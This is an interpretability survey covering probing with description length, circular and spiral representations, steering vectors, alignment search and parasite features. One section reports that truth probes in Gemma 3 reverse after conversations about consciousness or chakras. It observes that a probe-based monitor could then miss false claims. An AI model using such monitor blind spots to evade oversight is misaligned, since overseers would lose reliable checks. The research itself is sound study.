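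In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure effort as well as accuracy by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in batches. After each batch, both sides fit the same probe to all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next batch in fewer bits. If there are two possible labels, sending the correct one takes about 0.15 bits when the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 1 bit when the probe gives it a probability of 0.5.

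Suppose probes on two layers are trained on the same 1,000 binary labels, and both end up giving every correct label a probability of 0.9. If one probe learns nothing until it has seen 100 examples and then reaches that level, its total is about 237 bits. If the other needs 800 examples, its total is about 830 bits, even though the final accuracy is the same. Voita and Titov's other version counts the bits needed to describe the probe, which penalises complicated probes much as a norm bound penalises probe vectors with large norms. They developed these measures because accuracy was often nearly the same for pretrained and random networks, or for real and random labels.

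Comparing a trained model with its own early checkpoints can expose problems in the data. OLMo 3 7B is a language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. At layer 15, its average activation for harmful prompts from one dataset minus its average for harmless prompts from another gives a direction that separates new prompts from the same two datasets, even near initialisation. Its AUROC is around 0.9, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

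An untrained network has no concept of harm, but its activations still depend on the words in the prompt. Rewriting the test prompts in different words lowered the scores from early in training to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm, though violence and privacy stayed near the maximum. A stricter test used harmless prompts with the same sentence structure as the harmful ones. The untrained network then scored close to 0.5, and the score rose over training, as one would expect of a learned concept. Paraphrasing those harmless prompts brought back some of the high early scores, because the harmless and harmful prompts again differed in style.

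### Circles, spirals and rare facts

According to Lee and colleagues' survey, months and days of the week each lie on a circle in intermediate layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Whether such a representation counts as linear depends on what the probe has to predict. If we number the days from 1 to 7, the best weighted sum of the two coordinates of an ideal circle explains only 66% of the variance, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours but have the numbers 7 and 1. But a classifier with one linear probe per day would get every day right, so its accuracy would not show that the days lie on a circle.

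Months are harder to separate than days because neighbouring months are only 30 degrees apart. A probe pointing at June that returns 1 for June returns 0.87 for May and July. On circles of the same size, the probe vector for a month must be about 2.8 times as long as the one for a day to give the same gap between the right answer and its neighbours. A bound on the probe's norm could therefore allow probes for all the days but none of the months.

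The survey also lists spirals for numbers in two-digit addition and for the periodic table. An ideal spiral for the number n has the coordinates

(n/100, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10)).

The first coordinate gives the size of the number, and the other two place its last digit on a circle. A linear probe can recover the number's size exactly from this spiral, although Lee and colleagues classify spirals as non-linear. The probe would fail to recover the last digit as a single number.

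The term "linear" is sometimes applied to curved paths too. Many sentence embeddings have a fixed length and so lie on a sphere, and adding a vector to one would usually move it off the sphere. Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, therefore model changes such as negation as movements along the sphere, and count their results as support for the linear representation hypothesis. For negation, the predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 across three models and seven languages. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the embeddings of the original and negated sentences already were, since a sentence and its negation share most of their words.

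Facts that relate one thing to another need a different test, because the answer is a vector instead of a number. Here the question is whether one matrix W and one constant vector b satisfy

φL(object) ≈ W·φl(subject) + b

for every pair in a relation, such as countries and their capitals. The subject's activations come from an intermediate layer l and the object's from the last layer L. According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that this tends to work in GPT-J and OLMo 7B when the subject and object often appear together in the training data. It worked for countries and capitals but not for companies and their chief executives.

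Earlier work had found the same contrast between these two relations even though language models had learned both well, so models can learn facts that such a linear map fails to capture. The link with frequency is a correlation, and common relations may also be simpler in other ways. Testing whether frequency is the cause would require training models on data that differ only in how often the pairs appear.

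### Whether a direction keeps its meaning in a conversation

Most probing studies use short, isolated texts. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well a probe for truth works as a conversation continues. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, followed by either "Yes" or "No". They fitted the probe to the activations at the answer token to predict whether the answer was true. For each question, they subtracted the probe's output for the false answer from its output for the true one, then added up the differences to score the probe. A negative total means that the probe's output was higher for false answers than for true ones, on average.

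A probe fitted without preceding conversation worked well on new questions. But when the user announced an "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the total became negative. The probe may have learned the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted new probes that also had to work on opposite day, and used them in the remaining tests.

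They then inserted conversations that another model had produced. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. Readings for general facts stayed roughly the same, but those for questions related to the conversation reversed. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the related conversation |
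|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% after either one |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The probe still worked for general facts in the middle of these conversations, so the direction still carried information. It may track what is true according to the character the model is playing. That target function would differ from truth, although the two agree in ordinary contexts, just as "mine" and "black" agree on black's turns in Othello.

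A scripted argument between two copies of a model supports this interpretation. One copy claimed to be conscious and the other denied it, and the readings switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Two science fiction stories, one about a language model that becomes conscious and one about a civilisation inside the sun, changed the readings much less. A monitor that stops a conversation when the model's statements read as false could therefore miss the claims about chakras, which read as true by that point.

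The results for general facts are stable partly because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer where the probe worked best on general questions, and their tests for this choice included the conversations themselves. The reversals don't depend much on that choice, since they appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as the probe could reliably read truth, and continued through the later layers. The chakra conversation is a better test than the one about consciousness, because the correct answers about consciousness are open to dispute.

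Burns and colleagues' contrast-consistent search, which finds a truth direction without labels, had similar problems. It usually beat guessing when there was no conversation. With a long conversation, it usually did worse than guessing on questions related to that conversation and was sometimes unreliable even for general facts.

The reversals also grew with model size. In Gemma 3, the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change, and the reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion model than in the 27-billion one. A probe that looks stable in a small model may therefore be less stable in a larger one from the same family.

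## Intervention studies: whether the network uses what a probe finds

Probing can show that a layer contains readable information about a concept, but not that later layers use it. Suppose we give the XOR network a third hidden unit that copies x1 and has an outgoing weight of 0. A probe of length 1 now reads x1 exactly on every input, but the output can't depend on the unit. Language models may contain similar cases, because a layer can carry information that comes straight from the input or serves some other task.

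Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for an internal state to represent a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. A probe tests only the first condition. To test the second, researchers edit the activations and check whether the output changes as it should if the network uses the property. If the edit gives the state a false value, the network should make the corresponding mistake. After such an edit, Othello-GPT predicted moves that were legal only on the edited board.

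Three kinds of edit are common. Here h is the original activation vector.

| Edit | New activation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Add a steering vector v | h + λv | The vector may change the output by a route that ordinary inputs never use |
| Project out a direction u of length 1 | h − (u·h)u | Another copy of the concept may make up for the loss |
| Swap in part of another input's activation | h with some coordinates replaced, after a change of coordinates | The change of coordinates may itself create the effect |

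### Probe weights or mean differences

There are two obvious steering vectors for a concept. One is the weight vector of a fitted probe, and the other is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives the relation between them for one common probe, linear discriminant analysis:

probe weights ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

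Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages, and Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group. The directions are the same if the activations within a group vary equally in all directions. Otherwise, the probe uses some units to cancel unrelated variation in others.

Suppose one unit's activation is truth + topic and another's is topic alone, where truth is 0 or 1 and topic varies independently. The best probe for truth is (1, −1), because subtracting the second unit cancels the topic. The difference between the mean activations at truth = 1 and truth = 0 is (1, 0). Adding this mean difference raises the probe's reading by 1 and leaves the topic unit unchanged. Adding half the probe weights, (0.5, −0.5), also raises the reading by 1, but it changes the topic as well as the truth value, because it lowers the topic unit by 0.5.

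The step size affects any comparison of the two directions. If both vectors have length 1, the probe direction raises the reading by 1.41 and the mean difference raises it by 1, so the probe direction looks stronger, but it also lowers the topic unit by 0.71. It would be fairer to choose a separate step size for each vector, so that both change the concept by the same amount, and then compare the side effects.

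A mean difference can capture more than the intended concept. If the true statements in the data are about one topic more often than the false ones, the difference includes that topic. Braun reduces this risk by pairing each question with two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't.

Braun also keeps the mean difference at its original length, so a multiplier of 1 moves the average negative example onto the average positive one. The multipliers run from −1.5 to 1.5. A multiplier of 1.5 moves an activation at the positive average past it by 1.5 times the distance between the two averages, to where ordinary activations may be rare. Braun cites earlier findings that strong steering can make a model's text worse.

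### Why steering fails on some inputs

Steering often works on average but has no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs. Braun studied this in Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. By default, Braun computed the steering vector for each set from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others. Braun took the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour, minus its score for the other answer, and measured how much steering changed this difference. Braun also recorded the share of inputs on which steering changed the difference in the wrong direction.

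Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours were easier to steer:

- **Agreement in direction.** Each pair of answers gives one activation difference, and Braun measured its cosine similarity with the average difference. If the average has length 1 and each pair adds an unrelated component of length 2 at right angles to it, the similarity is only 0.45.
- **Separation.** Braun projected the activations onto the steering direction and divided the distance between the two group averages by the typical spread within a group. Steering was more reliable when the groups overlapped less.

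Braun also compared steering vectors built from seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with vectors from one prompt type tended to be hard to steer with the others. These results agree with Venkatesh and Kurapath's point that different steering vectors can have about the same effect, and suggest that the wording of the training prompts is not the main cause of unreliable steering.

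Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because low agreement would also arise if a behaviour combined several linear concepts and different questions depended on different ones.

The effect of an edit also depends on the layers after it. At the output layer, adding a vector changes the log-odds between two answers by the same amount in every context. If adding the same vector at an earlier layer has different effects on different inputs, the difference must come from the non-linear computation between the edit and the output. This could happen even if the concept were perfectly linear at the edited layer.

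### Swapping one variable

A swap tests a more specific claim, that part of the activation vector plays the role of one variable in an algorithm. Suppose the task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. For the input A, A, B, C, the answer is no because only the first pair matches. One algorithm first computes a variable that is true if the first pair matches and false otherwise. If we replace its value with the one for the input D, E, F, F, it becomes false, so neither pair counts as matching and the algorithm's answer becomes yes.

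Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe a method called distributed alignment search that looks for such a variable in a network:

1. Choose a layer and the number of coordinates that the variable may occupy.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and apply the same invertible function, called an alignment map, to both activation vectors. The standard choice is a rotation or reflection.
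3. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector, undo the map, and let the network continue.
4. Train the map, but not the network, until the network's answers match those the algorithm gives after the same swap.

The score is the share of new input pairs for which the answers match. A high score means the network behaves as if the chosen coordinates held the variable.

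Sutter and colleagues trained a three-layer network with 16 units per layer on this task. The scores for the matching variables fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps, but were nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. So whether the third layer appeared to contain these variables depended on which maps the researchers allowed.

### An unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

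Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that solves it. The theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some activation vector makes the network give that answer.
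- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof treats the map as a lookup table. Different inputs have different activation vectors, so each vector identifies its input and therefore the value of every variable in the algorithm. An invertible map can relabel these vectors so that one coordinate gives a variable's value and the others identify the input. Swapping that coordinate can create a combination that no input produces, and the map's inverse can send this combination to any unused vector. By the third condition, some vector gives the answer that the algorithm requires. Small changes to that vector don't change the answer, so there are enough suitable vectors to give each combination its own. The proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

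The XOR network doesn't meet the second condition, so even an unrestricted map can't find x1 in its hidden layer. But Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely meets the condition, if we ignore rounding in computer arithmetic.

The theorem establishes only that a suitable map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. The task was to complete texts such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and "Kristi gave it to" is followed by "Juana". The variable was whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only those with 160 and 410 million learned the task. Yet non-linear maps gave near-perfect scores for randomly initialised versions of every size. A random network can't do the task, so the map must have supplied the missing computation.

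The scores of linear maps, by contrast, roughly followed the 410-million-parameter model's own accuracy during training and came close to perfect only at the end. In the task with two pairs of objects, the most complex non-linear maps scored over 80% on a random network, while simpler maps improved as the network learned. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they can also add something the network lacks.

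The clearest comparison comes from networks whose algorithm the researchers knew. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to compute (a AND b) OR (b AND c) using one of two algorithms, and tested for both. One algorithm computes the two ANDs and then combines them with OR. The other computes (a OR c) and then takes the AND of that result and b.

| Algorithm the network learned | Score for that algorithm, linear map | Score for the other algorithm, linear map | Either algorithm, non-linear map |
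|---|---|---|---|
| Two ANDs, then OR | Perfect | About 0.75 | Almost no difference |
| OR, then AND | Perfect | About 0.65 | Perfect for both |

Only the linear maps identified the right algorithm. This depended on the network storing the variables in a form that a linear map can separate, which the researchers had trained it to do. When a linear search fails on an ordinary network, the variable may be absent or stored non-linearly. In the small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues studied, linear edits failed even though the tokens were stored in onion form. Restricting a search to linear maps therefore assumes that the network stores variables linearly, so the search cannot show that all variables are stored that way.

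Sutter and colleagues find the linear hypothesis somewhat appealing because the linear scores follow the model's accuracy so closely, but say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument.

### Is the choice of map part of the explanation?

Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem with an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition of "implements", a physical system implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, if some invertible map makes interventions on the network match interventions on the algorithm, because someone could use that map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. Another response is to tighten the definition.

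They deny that every such implementation is a good explanation. An explanation should help predict what a network will do on untried inputs, after further training, or on a task that nobody has fully specified. A map that works like a lookup table is unlikely to do this. On their view, the right class of maps depends on the network, the task and the purpose of the explanation, and may be linear in some cases and not in others.

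An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this view. When they tested on names that had not appeared in training, they could no longer find a working non-linear map for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one even when non-linear maps were allowed. But the result depends on which parts of the test are new, since the random networks had passed a test with new sentences and familiar names.

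### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can also pass such tests for the wrong reason, by connecting a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output. The paper calls the result a parasite feature.

For a linear map that swaps one coordinate, the edited activation is

h_base + (r·(h_source − h_base))·w.

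The vector r reads the coordinate and w writes it, with r·w = 1. For a rotation, r and w are the same unit vector.

An adapted version of the paper's example uses two units. The first stores the subject's gender (−1 for "man", 1 for "woman") and has no effect on the output. The second controls the verb (negative for "is", positive for "are"). All subjects are singular, so the second unit is always −1. Let r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Swapping the gender of "woman" into a sentence about a man adds 2 to both units. The verb unit changes from −1 to 1, so the model writes "are". Gender appears to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender unit.

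The paper proves that a linear map can create this effect under three conditions. One direction must separate the inputs into two groups by the first concept, and another must control the output. The gap between the groups must be large enough, relative to the spread within each group, that a swap between groups changes the output but a swap within a group does not. The two directions can be orthogonal and the concepts unrelated.

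The theorem also requires the network to already give the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs, a condition the paper doesn't state. If the base and source are the same, the swap changes nothing, so a model that writes "is" after "the woman" can't match an algorithm that requires "are". In the gender example, running the model without an edit is enough to reject the algorithm.

The maps in the experiments were only slightly more flexible than rotations. They rotated the whole activation vector and then applied a linear map to two coordinates. The effect on the output is the factor by which the swap raised the odds of the intended word, calculated here from the paper's log-odds.

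| Model | What the map linked | Rotation | Rotation plus linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, best layer | Gender to verb number | 8 times | 17 times |
| GPT-2 medium, best layer | Gender to verb number | 13 times | 12 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | Food or entertainment to sentiment | Not reported | About 37 times |

The GPT-2 result suggests that rotations may also find parasite features, and the paper proves that they can under stricter conditions. The sentiment test used new nouns and adjectives, so a parasite feature can generalise to new words. This is unsurprising if the model does separate food from entertainment and does have a sentiment direction, because then only the link between them is false. The algorithm would still fail Geiger and colleagues' standard, because it wrongly predicts the model's ordinary answers.

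Addition is a harder case because the algorithm normally gives the right answers. To compute 27 + 64, one can add the last digits, carry the one, and add it to the tens. Replacing this carry with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work using rotations failed to find the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, although the model gets over 99% of such sums right. The more flexible maps succeeded, which might suggest that they found the variable the model really uses.

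Sutter and colleagues (2026) give three reasons to doubt this:

- **Moving through the plane.** They moved activations to many points in the two dimensions that the map had found. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. In a comparison with ordinary number agreement in Pythia-1B, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own answers.
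- **Other amounts.** The same carry information could be made to change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible algorithm for addition would do this.
- **Projection.** Removing the two dimensions lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average.

The projection result shows that the model depends very little on these two dimensions, although the drop is about two and a half times the reported variation among the random pairs. The model may also have another copy of the carry or be able to compensate for the loss. The test with other amounts shows that the method is too flexible, since it would find a link whether or not the model used the carry. Together, the results are good evidence that the map did not find the model's own carry variable, but the model may still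 have one elsewhere, perhaps in a non-linear form.

Researchers also dispute whether such links are always misleading. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion, in which the direction that controls the output is inactive on ordinary inputs. Wu and colleagues replied that using directions with no effect on the output does not by itself make an intervention wrong. Sutter and colleagues (2026) base their objection on the lack of a causal connection between the two directions, which is harder to establish than the directions' effects.

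### Restricting the map or the length of the vectors

A norm bound limits how far a probe can magnify small differences. Restricting alignment maps to rotations does something similar, but it also limits how the edit is written. Multiplying r by a number and dividing w by it leaves the swap unchanged, so the relevant quantity is the product of their lengths,

κ = ‖r‖·‖w‖.

Because r·w = 1, the cosine of the angle between r and w is 1/κ. A κ of 1 gives the same swaps as a rotation, and setting no limit on κ allows every linear map.

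Suppose two groups of inputs differ by a distance D along one direction, and the output depends on a direction at right angles to it. The furthest that a swap can move an activation along the output direction is

D·(κ + √(κ² − 1))/2.

| Limit on κ | Furthest move |
|---|---|
| 1 (rotations) | 0.5 D |
| 1.25 | 1.0 D |
| 2 | 1.87 D |
| 5 | 4.95 D |

In the gender example, D is 2 and the verb unit has to move by more than 1. A rotation can move it by only 1, so it fails. If we double the activation of the gender unit, D becomes 4 and a rotation succeeds. The gender unit has no outgoing weights, so doubling its activation doesn't change the model's behavior. Whether a rotation succeeds therefore depends on the scale of the units, as τ does.

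Allowing all linear maps, however, can make the test nearly meaningless on a small dataset. If the inputs' activation vectors are linearly independent, a probe can fit any labels exactly, so any division of the inputs into two groups could appear to control any output that has a steering direction. When the groups differ only slightly, this requires a large κ, so limiting κ would rule it out. Testing on new inputs would also rule it out.

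A norm bound on the probe alone does not help with the gender unit, because a probe of length 1 reads it perfectly. Limiting κ doesn't help either, because any limit that allows the correct edit in the XOR network also allows the false one in the gender example. Changing XOR without disturbing AND requires r = (1, −2) and w = (1, 0), which gives a κ of 2.24, while the false link from gender to the verb works with any κ above 1. To tell the two edits apart, a researcher has to know how the output depends on each unit when the activations are unedited.
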